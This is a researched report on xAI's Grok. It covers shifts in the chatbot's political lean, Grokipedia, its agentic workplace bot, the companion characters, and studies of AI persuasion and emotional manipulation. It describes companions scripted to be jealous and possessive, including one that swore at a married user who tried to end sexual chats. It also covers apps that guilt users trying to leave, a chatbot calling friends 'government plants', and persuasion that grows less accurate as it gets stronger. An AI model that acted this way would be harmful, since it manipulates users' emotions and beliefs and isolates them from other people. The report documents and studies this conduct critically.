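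Timoneda had put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February. That model answered few questions, but its answers agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but had largely stopped agreeing with liberals. If refusals count as neutral, the overall average only fell from 5.10 to 4.72, so a simple bias score would not have shown the change. He can't say whether xAI intended it. The direction matches the company's history, since xAI promised to make Grok more neutral after a 2023 audit found that it leaned left, and by 2025 its answers had shifted to the right. He tested Grok through the API, without the @grok bot's prompt, and xAI has since released two newer models, so the results may not describe what people see on X today.

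Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-played political dilemmas. On their scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), Grok averaged −7.81 and the others averaged between +25 and +39. Grok's scores varied so much between dilemmas that its average could differ from zero by chance. But zero may not be the true centre, because the AI judges scored a deliberately balanced reply at about +15. Measured from +15, Grok leaned right about as much as the most liberal model, Meta's Llama, leaned left. Grok also scored far higher than the others for moral certainty. That may matter more for persuasion than its political lean, because people often mistake confidence for knowledge.

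Musk's main complaint about rival sources is that they are biased, and xAI's answer to Wikipedia is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four AI models, including Grok, judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and was harsher on social liberals. Wikipedia favoured social liberals, so Musk's complaint about it has some merit.

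*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) adds that Grokipedia's biographies place politicians further out on both left and right than Wikipedia's do. For example, Grokipedia's sentence about Ohio governor Mike DeWine signing an abortion ban begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", an accurate description that Wikipedia's sentence doesn't include. Accurate text can be slanted, so a chatbot could pass every fact-check and still push readers in one direction.

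### On X, in the app and at work

Since March 2025, X users have been able to call on Grok publicly by tagging it in a post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 of these exchanges from the first three months. Four in five took place under an existing post. People mostly wanted information (37%) or asked whether something was true (18%), and politics was the most common subject. Grok typically answered in under three minutes.

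Grok on X answers many individual questions, but each reply reaches few people. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, and 77% of the users in the sample had asked only once. Renault and colleagues put fact-checks at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in some seven months.

Grok also competes with Community Notes, a slower system in which volunteers propose corrections to posts and X displays a note only when contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that the first such note took a median of 21 hours to appear, and that in 86% of these cases someone had asked Grok first. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou estimated that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok arrived than they otherwise would have. Grok may not be the cause, because the programme was already losing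 momentum, and Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether it later received a helpful note. If people do switch from Community Notes to Grok, they will be relying on answers that depend on xAI's settings instead of notes that require agreement between people who usually disagree.

Conversations in Grok's own app are private, so other people can't see a bad answer and object to it. xAI advertised Grok 4.1 there as "compelling to speak with" and especially good at emotional conversation. Users can also speak with Grok aloud in the app or in a Tesla, which gives the persona a voice. Researchers have studied Grok's public replies far more closely than these private exchanges, where the persona has more time to influence someone.

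Grok Bot is less conversational. It works on a computer in the cloud, signs in to the user's applications and keeps working while the user is away, returning when it has finished or needs approval, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026). It can also operate websites that don't provide a way for other software to connect. Constantin reports that, since late September, colleagues have been able to share one Bot through the office messaging service Slack. SpaceXAI listed sales messages and marketing campaigns among the Bot's early uses in its launch announcement. A persuasive message from Grok Bot may therefore reach people who never chose to use it and don't know that it wrote to them.

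If Grok Bot passes a request to an outside model such as Anthropic's Claude, the outside company has trained the underlying character, but xAI can still supply the instructions and the name. Users may not be able to tell which model answered. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026) found a help page from SpaceX's subsidiary Cursor saying that Grok Bot does not show this, and an xAI security page saying that usage records do. Both statements could be true if only administrators see the records. The Stochastic Parrot is an automated outlet, so its account needs checking.

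### One operator and many conversations

Timoneda distinguishes Musk's control of Grok from the power newspaper owners have always had over what large numbers of people read. A newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, and anyone can quote it and attack it, while a chatbot writes a separate text for each person, using what that person has revealed. A user who gets a refusal has no way of knowing that someone with different politics got an answer.

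This makes a subtle change much harder to catch than a crude one. People quickly noticed the "white genocide" replies because they were public and absurdly off topic. Nobody could have seen from a single conversation that Grok 4.3 gave climate sceptics weaker answers than it gave other people. Timoneda found it by repeating the same script 50 times for each kind of user. The failures that became famous in 2025 were therefore the easy ones to detect, and we can infer little from them about how many subtler changes there have been.

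Influence of this kind doesn't require super-persuasion. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks do. That effect is ordinary, and beneficial when the verdict is right. But if ten million people asked a chatbot about the same issue and a change to its prompt swayed one in a hundred of them, it would change 100,000 minds in the same direction, though no single conversation would look remarkable. Human persuaders can have effects of that size too, but they seldom all change their message at once because one person has edited a file.

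Grok's present influence has limits. Most people in the X sample used it once, and anyone who distrusts it can ask a competitor. Many seem to do this already, since people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. When participants in the experiment knew a verdict came from Grok, their response also depended on their party. Musk's reputation therefore makes Grok less likely to influence some people, though it may lead others to trust it too much.

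That protection depends on people knowing the source, but they also encounter Grok's output without its name attached. By March 2026 other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, and a user of one of those systems may never notice where a sentence came from. An employee's edit, a grader's taste or a model's prediction of what its owner would like can also change what people hear without Musk intending it, as the events of 2025 suggest. Outsiders could detect more of these changes if xAI ran tests like Timoneda's on each release and published how often Grok answers each kind of user and what it says.

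## How Grok's companions are designed to form attachments

The animated companions in Grok's app run on a language model, like the rest of Grok, but xAI has given them a body, a voice, a personality and a score that rises with use. If Musk's warning was mainly about emotional attachment, it applies to these companions more than to xAI's other products. The company has published little about how they work, so most of the detail comes from instructions journalists found in its website's code and from people who used or tested the characters.

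### The characters and their price

Musk announced the companions on 14 July 2025, days after Grok's antisemitic posts. He called it a "soft launch" for subscribers to SuperGrok, the $30-a-month version of the chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. The first two characters were Ani, a flirtatious anime-style young woman, and Rudi, a red panda with a foul-mouthed second personality called Bad Rudi. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* repeats an exchange in which a TechCrunch reporter suggested going to a synagogue and Bad Rudi proposed setting it on fire. The announcement got nearly 30 million views on X within 48 hours, according to Gizmodo's *Praise and Addiction Fears*.

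Valentine, a romantic male character, came soon afterwards. Musk said the character was inspired by Edward Cullen from *Twilight* and Christian Grey from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, according to Futurism's *If Elon Musk Is So Concerned About Falling Birthrates*. Mika had joined them by February 2026, according to AI Companion Blog's *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), which also covers the companions' spread from iPhones to Android that spring. The blog is a weak source, since a later post describes all the characters as having been "brand new" in February, when Ani was seven months old.

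It is less clear what xAI still offered in late 2026. AppFollow's *Grok AI* preserves a copy of the company's App Store description, dated 24 July, that advertised Ani, Rudi and Valentine. But the description left out Mika and still promoted Grok 4, more than two weeks after xAI had released Grok 4.5, so the company may not have updated it. The companions were probably still available that autumn, but the July description doesn't prove it.

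In June 2026 the standard SuperGrok subscription still cost $30, according to xAI's App Store listing, *Grok*. A "Lite" version started at $10, and the most expensive version, SuperGrok Heavy, cost $300. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. According to its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), free users get some access to the companions and subscribers get more.

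### A body, a voice and a shared past

When Ani appears on the screen, soft jazz plays and hearts float into the air. She spins or jumps on command, speaks in a low voice, and wears whatever clothes and hairstyle the user picks. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a 2025 New York Times report, Conger adds that Ani's character is 22 and that Valentine's is about 27, with shaggy hair and a vaguely British accent. Both flirt with users of any gender. Buttons labelled "surprise me" or "travel stories" help users who can't think of anything to say.

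A companion's animated body reacts visibly to what the user has just said, which text alone can't do. xAI advertises this, describing Ani as "a charmer who blushes and sends hearts as your bond grows". The company is selling users a bond with the character and uses the animation to show it growing.

A bond also needs shared history. A language model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, so the app has to store earlier exchanges and give them back to the model as text. The companion can then refer to yesterday's job interview. The longer someone uses the app, the more shared history they would lose by leaving. Users can also erase the companion's memory of them, which no one can do with a human partner. Carlos, one of the users Conger interviewed, deleted his chats with Ani in August 2025, which left Ani with no memory of him.

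The characters describe their memory differently. A woman named Vivian had been talking to Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, and when someone asked the character about their relationship, it answered that it felt bonded "not by data but by real moments", although what it had was stored data. Common Sense Media's testers also met companions that claimed to be "real" and to think about the user between conversations. Vivian may have known how the software works, and people can enjoy a character's lines without believing them. But these claims contradict the fact that would most help a user keep some distance, which is that the companions are software.

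### Instructions to be jealous

The instructions xAI gave the characters are the best evidence of what it wanted from them. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in early 2026, quotes source code from Grok.com that the newspaper obtained and verified. Ani's instructions included "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS", along with directions to shout expletives when jealous and to be sexually forward. At the launch, MediaPost quoted instructions that shared some of this wording and also described Ani as "codependent".

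Another companion was instructed to create a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now". A third was instructed to bring up a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. These instructions were not among the prompts xAI says it publishes, so customers had no official way to learn that Ani's jealousy was scripted. The wording may have changed since.

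Jealousy flatters people because it implies that someone badly wants their attention. It also makes leaving unpleasant, since the user has to either upset the character or stay to soothe it. A defender could reply that Ani is fiction, that jealous lovers are common in romance novels and dating games, and that adults may choose this kind of drama. This is a good defence as long as the drama stops when the user wants it to.

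Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, regretted their sexual conversations and told her that he was married and wanted to stop having them. "She just went berserk on me," he told Conger. The character swore at him and acted jealous, and when he pointed out that she was an AI and this was real life, she reacted as if he had insulted her. He is only one user, but his account closely matches the leaked instructions, and he gave it before the Post published its investigation. In Common Sense Media's tests, companions were also possessive and presented themselves as more understanding and trustworthy than the user's real friends.

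### Points, streaks and notifications

Users of Ani and Valentine also earn points for having long conversations, sharing their hopes and dreams, and remembering what they talked about before, according to online guides that Conger consulted. Points raise the user's level, and higher levels unlock more sexual content, such as more revealing clothes for Ani. Common Sense Media found that users could unlock clothing by keeping up a "streak" of unbroken use, and could raise the relationship level by doing things the companion "likes".

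The score gives users a reason to keep talking after they run out of things to say. The app also awards points for sharing hopes and dreams. People tend to feel closer to those they have confided in, so these points reward the behaviour that makes users attached. Unlike visitors to a pornographic website, who see sexual material straight away, Ani's users have to earn it by building a relationship with her, or at least acting as if they are.

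The result is called a relationship level, although it largely measures use. One reviewer at AI Companion Blog reached level 5 with Ani after 90 days, about 140 hours of conversation and $90 in fees. That is more than an hour and a half a day, though a reviewer has reasons to persist that other customers don't.

Streaks and levels can be harmless. Language-learning apps use them to get people to practise, and most users are glad of it afterwards. Common Sense Media points out that social media, mobile games and online gambling use them too, and concludes that xAI designed the companions to create dependency. Its testers could observe the features but not the designers' intentions, so the tests do not establish this conclusion.

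The companions also start conversations by sending notifications to the user's phone that invite them to continue, sometimes in the middle of a sexual scenario. A user who has decided to stop therefore has to ignore these invitations as well as avoid opening the app. When a tester suggested talking "all night", the companion agreed immediately and did not mention sleep.

Better evidence of intent comes from inside the company. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had promoted a new measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, which recorded how long people spent conversing with Grok. The measure covered the whole chatbot, so it doesn't prove that anyone added the streaks or the jealousy to raise it. But every feature described here would raise it, and it doesn't distinguish time that a lonely person enjoyed from time they regretted.

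### Age settings

When the companions launched, Apple's App Store rated the Grok app for ages 12 and up. Euronews (2025) reported Grok's assurance that children could not reach the sexual version of Ani, because it required explicit commands and age authentication. Conger found that users only had to enter a birth year to pass the age check.

Common Sense Media tested Grok with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. The website didn't ask for their age, and the app accepted any birth date without checking it. Entering an adult's birth date gave full access, while entering a teenager's limited the user to one companion, Good Rudi, the polite version of the red panda.

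Good Rudi was not reliably safe either. After long conversations with teenage accounts, it began to answer in the adult companions' voices and engage in sexual role-play. In April 2026 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, said its own research had also found Good Rudi capable of sexually explicit conversation (NCOSE (2026)). Both organisations want tighter rules for products like this one, but anyone with a phone and enough time could have repeated the test, so the finding doesn't depend on their opinions.

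By June 2026 the age rating had risen to 16 in at least one country's App Store, still two years below xAI's own minimum age for using Ani.

### How xAI made Ani

Musk left his US government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping in the office. Ani appeared within weeks, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that he had personally overseen her creation. According to Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a short Russian summary (the title means roughly "Elon Musk demanded xAI women employees' appearance and voices"), the company required female employees to provide recordings of their faces and voices to make the AI behave more realistically. They signed contracts that in effect let xAI use their likenesses commercially forever. Some of them worried about how the company would use their likenesses, but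 it had made participation in the project, called "Skippy", a condition of the job.

The summary doesn't establish that Ani has any particular employee's face or voice, and training a model on many people's expressions is different from copying one person. The women's objection applies in both cases, because they had taken jobs at an AI company and then had to use their own faces and voices to help make a virtual girlfriend.

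Other staff had to work with users' conversations. Before Musk's return, xAI had asked the team that trains Grok's responses to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would encounter sexual, violent and disturbing material that might traumatise them. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI had originally told reviewers to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 xAI had reversed this policy, and a team working on speech regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations. The companions' sexual behaviour therefore came from training as well as from a few lines in a prompt, so deleting those lines might not remove it.

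Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reports that some workers said they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, said that a company that doesn't draw a hard line against unpleasant content has more grey areas to deal with. A rule against all sexual material is crude, but reviewers can apply it quickly.

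xAI also had plans for characters that were not romantic. In 2025 the technology publication 404 Media found prompts for several unreleased personas in the code of Grok's website, as MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* describes. They included a doctor, a therapist, a loyal friend, a homework helper and a "crazy conspiracist". The last of these was to spend a lot of time on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to hold wild theories about everything and to believe them sincerely. Its prompt ended with an instruction to keep the human engaged by asking follow-up questions.

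MediaPost didn't know whether xAI would release any of them. At least two were later released in some form. Common Sense Media found conspiracy and therapist modes in Grok, though not as animated characters. It also recorded Grok agreeing with a tester that friends were "just government plants" and that real bonds existed only "between two awake minds like us". Ani, as a jealous companion, competes with the people in a user's life, and a conspiracy theory like this one makes those people seem untrustworthy. A user who accepted this false belief would have a reason to prefer the chatbot's company, so persuasion and attachment would reinforce each other.

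### What the companions are worth to xAI

xAI needed customers in 2025. It was spending about $1 billion a month and expected revenue of only $500 million for the whole year, according to Bloomberg figures that Futurism repeats. Its larger rivals had mostly left sexual chatbots alone, because of the risk to their reputations and the attention of regulators. OpenAI planned to offer erotica to verified adults but dropped the idea in March 2026, amid concerns from investors and its own staff (Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026)). Ani therefore gave xAI something to sell that the leading chatbots lacked. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer products, saw a wider commercial logic. AI companies know, she told Conger, that "emotional attachment means more engagement and more market share".

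In June 2026, The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic (cited in Gruber, 2026). This is the figure critics quote most often. If it is roughly right, SpaceX did not mention a main use of Grok when it promoted the popularity of its video tools before selling shares to the public.

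But the figure is an estimate by two people, and it's unclear from the passage what they counted. "Traffic" could mean requests, computing time or data, and videos would count for far more in the last two. None of these measures the number of users. If one user in ten sends nine times as many requests as each of the others, that tenth accounts for half of all requests. The estimate also combines the companions with the image and video tools, so Ani's share could be large or tiny. Some users weren't looking for a relationship at all. Herald Business reports that even Grok's coding model received many requests for pornographic images, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

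User growth is also a poor guide to how much the companions are worth to the business, which remains unknown. Daily downloads of Grok rose by 72% in the first weeks of January 2026, but this was during a scandal over people using its image editor to make real women in photographs appear undressed. Axios noted that when xAI released Grok 4.5 in July, it presented the model mainly as a tool for programming and office work, so by then the companions were not what the company most wanted to be known for.

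### Would companions raise the birth rate?

Musk has long warned that falling birth rates could lead to the collapse of civilisation, and people objected to Ani on these grounds within hours of her launch. When one of them wrote "gg birthrates", gamer slang meaning that birth rates had lost, Musk replied, "Or maybe they get better." In August 2025 he predicted that AI would increase the birth rate, adding "Mark my words." According to Conger, he has also said that the companions will help people strengthen their real-world relationships.

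This could happen if, for example, a shy person practised flirting with Ani and became confident enough to ask someone out, or if someone recovering from a bad relationship realised they still wanted a partner. Vivian told Conger that since meeting Valentine she had become happier and more creative, and had started wearing make-up and writing poetry again. People who feel like this may well be more likely to meet a partner, though Vivian didn't say that she had met one or was looking.

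Futurism argues, by contrast, that an artificial partner who is always available and has no needs will make human partners seem like hard work, leaving people more isolated and with fewer of the relationships that lead to children. It accuses Musk of making money from lonely people while claiming to worry about the consequences. That accusation of hypocrisy could be fair even if companions turned out to have no effect on births, because it concerns what he could reasonably have expected when he launched them.

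Both sides assume that the companions' users would otherwise be dating, or could be. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion company Nomi AI, says that many of his customers are divorced or widowed. He has a product to defend, but if he is right, many of them may be past the age of having children, and the companion fills evenings they would otherwise spend alone. Grok's users may be younger, and if they are mostly single people in their twenties, both the critics' argument and Musk's are much stronger.

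Birth statistics can't yet show whether Ani affects the birth rate. The first children whose parents could have been influenced by Ani would have been born around April 2026, and too many other things affect the birth rate to isolate the effect of one app. An experiment on dating would be more informative. Researchers could give some single adults free access to a companion, ask others to wait, and compare how many in each group had gone on dates or begun a relationship after a year. They would still have to guess at the effect on births, but a companion that reduced dating would be unlikely to increase the number of children.

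Until someone does this, the design is the most relevant evidence, and it counts against Musk. A company that wanted companions to lead people back to one another could tell them to ask about the user's friends, encourage a first date and be gracious when the user found a partner. The instructions journalists have published from Ani's prompt instead tell her to demand the user's undivided adoration. Carlos already had the kind of relationship Musk says he wants to encourage, and when he tried to put his marriage first, the character swore at him.

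## What the evidence shows about AI's effect on beliefs, attachment and delusion

Researchers know far more about how AI changes beliefs than about how it affects attachment or delusion. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in persuasion experiments with control groups, and the experimenters questioned some of them again months later. Work on attachment and delusion relies more on surveys, replayed or scripted conversations, and interviews with people who came to harm. If Musk was mainly warning about attachment, the best evidence is about something he probably didn't have in mind, although it does help show whether AI is "persuasive", the word he used in his post.

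### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these people and a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

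xAI's Grok 3 moved opinions by 9.05 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by 8.62 points in its August 2024 version and by 11.76 in its March 2025 version. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference must come mostly from how OpenAI trained the later one to behave. Grok 3 was probably the largest model in the experiments, and it still did worse than the newer GPT-4o. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of only 1.59 points.

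Two other methods had larger effects. In one test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the user's mind most, and sent the user that reply. This added 2.32 points to the effect of openly available models and made a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The other method was to instruct a model to argue with facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

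Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. That is mildly reassuring about chatbots that know their users, but these models had only a few survey answers, while a companion chatbot may have months of private conversations.

The factors that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. But when told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o got only 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every factor set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

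The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

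Rand also helped lead a study of voters in three countries, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Chatbots argued for one of the candidates in a national election, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. The American experiment had 2,306 participants and took place two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in experiments from 2016 and 2020.

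Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because so many Americans already had firm opinions of Trump. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. The Star's *Studies* (2025) names GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek among the models, but no press account gives a result for Grok.

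### Grok against its rivals

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) includes Grok in its comparison of chatbots. The researchers ran two experiments with 19,145 people on American policy questions. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the video, which may explain part of the difference.

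Grok 4 raised support by 18.8 points, the least of the four models tested but still more than the video. In November 2025, when each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, Grok 4 again had the smallest effect. It moved the share of supporters by 11.8 points in the direction it argued for, compared with 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

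Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that facts are what persuade people. They gave chatbots the same instruction to argue with facts that the British experiments used, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 moved people by 11.0 points with it and 20.4 without it. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged the user to do something, such as sign a petition, while citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. The researchers do not treat this as cause and effect, because the chatbot may have urged action mainly when the user was already changing their mind.

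### AI against human experts

None of this tests super-persuasion, which requires a comparison with the best human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were six leading models, including Grok 4.20. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The persuaders' conversation partners did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

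| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was higher than the AI's average.

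The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The AI therefore seems to win by producing more words rather than by finding an irresistible argument. A political campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down, even if this advantage arguably made the original contest unfair. The result may matter less for companions that speak aloud, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. But a voice may persuade in ways that text can't, which these experiments did not test.

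In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, which left AI ahead by only 1.5 points. On this evidence, AI is already more persuasive in text than human experts, with an effect about 50% larger than that of the uncoached debaters. But most of the effect is temporary, so it falls well short of being able to change almost anyone's mind for good.

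More worryingly, participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot, as accurate ones did. People who can't tell good information from bad in a conversation have to rely on whoever built the chatbot to make it accurate.

AI can also change what people do. In a final experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by less than 7 pence. The researchers could not detect either effect when they offered people a new bonus four and a half months later.

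*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether chatbots, some running on Grok 4, could get people to sign petitions. The 14,779 participants were British adults, who could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did.

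So a chatbot can get people to act without first changing their minds, which fits the broad sense of "persuasive" that Musk may have intended. But signing a petition takes a minute, so getting people to do it doesn't show that the same methods could make someone leave a job or a spouse.

### How a small shift can decide a vote

An average shift of a few points can change the result of a vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that opinions on a referendum follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on a scale from 0 to 100, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20. Everyone above 50 votes yes. That threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, so about 40% vote yes. If a chatbot then moves everyone up by 5 points, the mean becomes 50 and the yes vote rises to 50%.

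The vote has gone from a clear defeat to a tie, though no individual has changed much and nobody has been one-shotted. The people who switch sides started between 45 and 50. They make up about a tenth of the population and were already nearly undecided. Someone who started at 20 is now at 25 and still votes no.

The example also assumes that every voter talks to the chatbot. If only one in ten does, the yes vote rises to about 41%, which would matter only in a close race. Even if everyone talked to the chatbot, the yes vote would settle between 41% and 42% if six-sevenths of the effect wore off, as it did in the 2026 follow-up. So a campaign would want these conversations to take place in the last few days before the vote.

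An average can also hide a minority who changed a lot. If one person in ten moved by 50 points and the rest not at all, the mean would rise by the same 5 points, and "one-shotted" would fairly describe that tenth. The contest with human experts provides some evidence of this. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it after a median of 14 minutes, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But some of those who switched probably started just below the midpoint, and the decay in the average suggests that many later drifted back.

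Experts disagree about whether laboratory experiments exaggerate the danger. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) that the experiments probably underestimate the effects, because people encounter AI constantly in everyday life, not just once. Rand, however, points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it. The experimenters paid their participants, and few people would spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about tuition fees without being paid.

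Both points are sound, and how much each matters depends on the product. A campaign has to attract people to its chatbot, whereas a companion chatbot already has users who return every day. No one yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people become harder to persuade.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user and, after four replies from the chatbot, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to the farewells from each of six apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, or pressed the user to answer a question. Others ignored the goodbye, or wrote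 as if the user needed their permission to go.

None of those three apps belongs to xAI. Ani's angry reaction to Carlos was similar, but one man's account can't show how often Grok's companions behave this way. The replies also don't reveal what the companies intended, since a model may have learned such lines from romantic fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. This part of the research used simulated users, so it measured what the apps do but not how many people give in.

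*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test designed mainly to study delusion, offers some evidence about Grok. It gave models excerpts from real conversations in which users had become delusional, and examined how each model would have replied. Among other behaviours, it measured relational ones, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user. Grok 4.20 showed relational behaviours in 53.4% of its scored replies, the highest rate of any model tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, at 7.1%.

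The researchers tested the general model, not Ani, so some of the companions' tendency to declare affection may come from the underlying model as well as xAI's instructions for the characters. The excerpts were chosen because the original chatbot had already behaved badly, so the result mainly shows how readily Grok continues a romance that is already under way.

People can also warm to a chatbot that has no romantic persona. In the fundraising experiment, participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, after conversations that lasted a median of ten minutes. Attachment usually starts with liking a conversation partner, although the two are not the same.

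A trial like the one that could test Musk's claim about birth rates could also test for attachment if the researchers asked users to stop using the AI for a week after a few months. This would give much stronger evidence than a count of clingy replies. The trial would also show how long attachment takes to form, and so whether "one-shotted" is accurate.

### Teenagers and Grok

BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok’s companions …* reports that 72% of American teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey said they had tried an AI companion at least once. The survey's definition of a companion included ChatGPT or Claude when someone used them for a personal conversation, so the figure does not measure how many teenagers have an artificial girlfriend.

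Other answers in the survey were more reassuring. According to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*, 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with their real friends than with companions, and half of teenagers distrusted what companions told them. But 23% trusted companions "quite a bit" or "completely", and younger teenagers were more trusting of their advice. A single survey can't show whether companions keep the other 20% of users away from their friends or whether those teenagers already had few friends.

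For Grok in particular, the main evidence is the risk assessment that Common Sense Media published in January 2026, which covered the mobile app, the website and the @grok account on X. Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because of the weak age checks and Good Rudi's sexual role-play, but also because of problems outside the companions. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that even with the Kids Mode setting on, Grok used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail.

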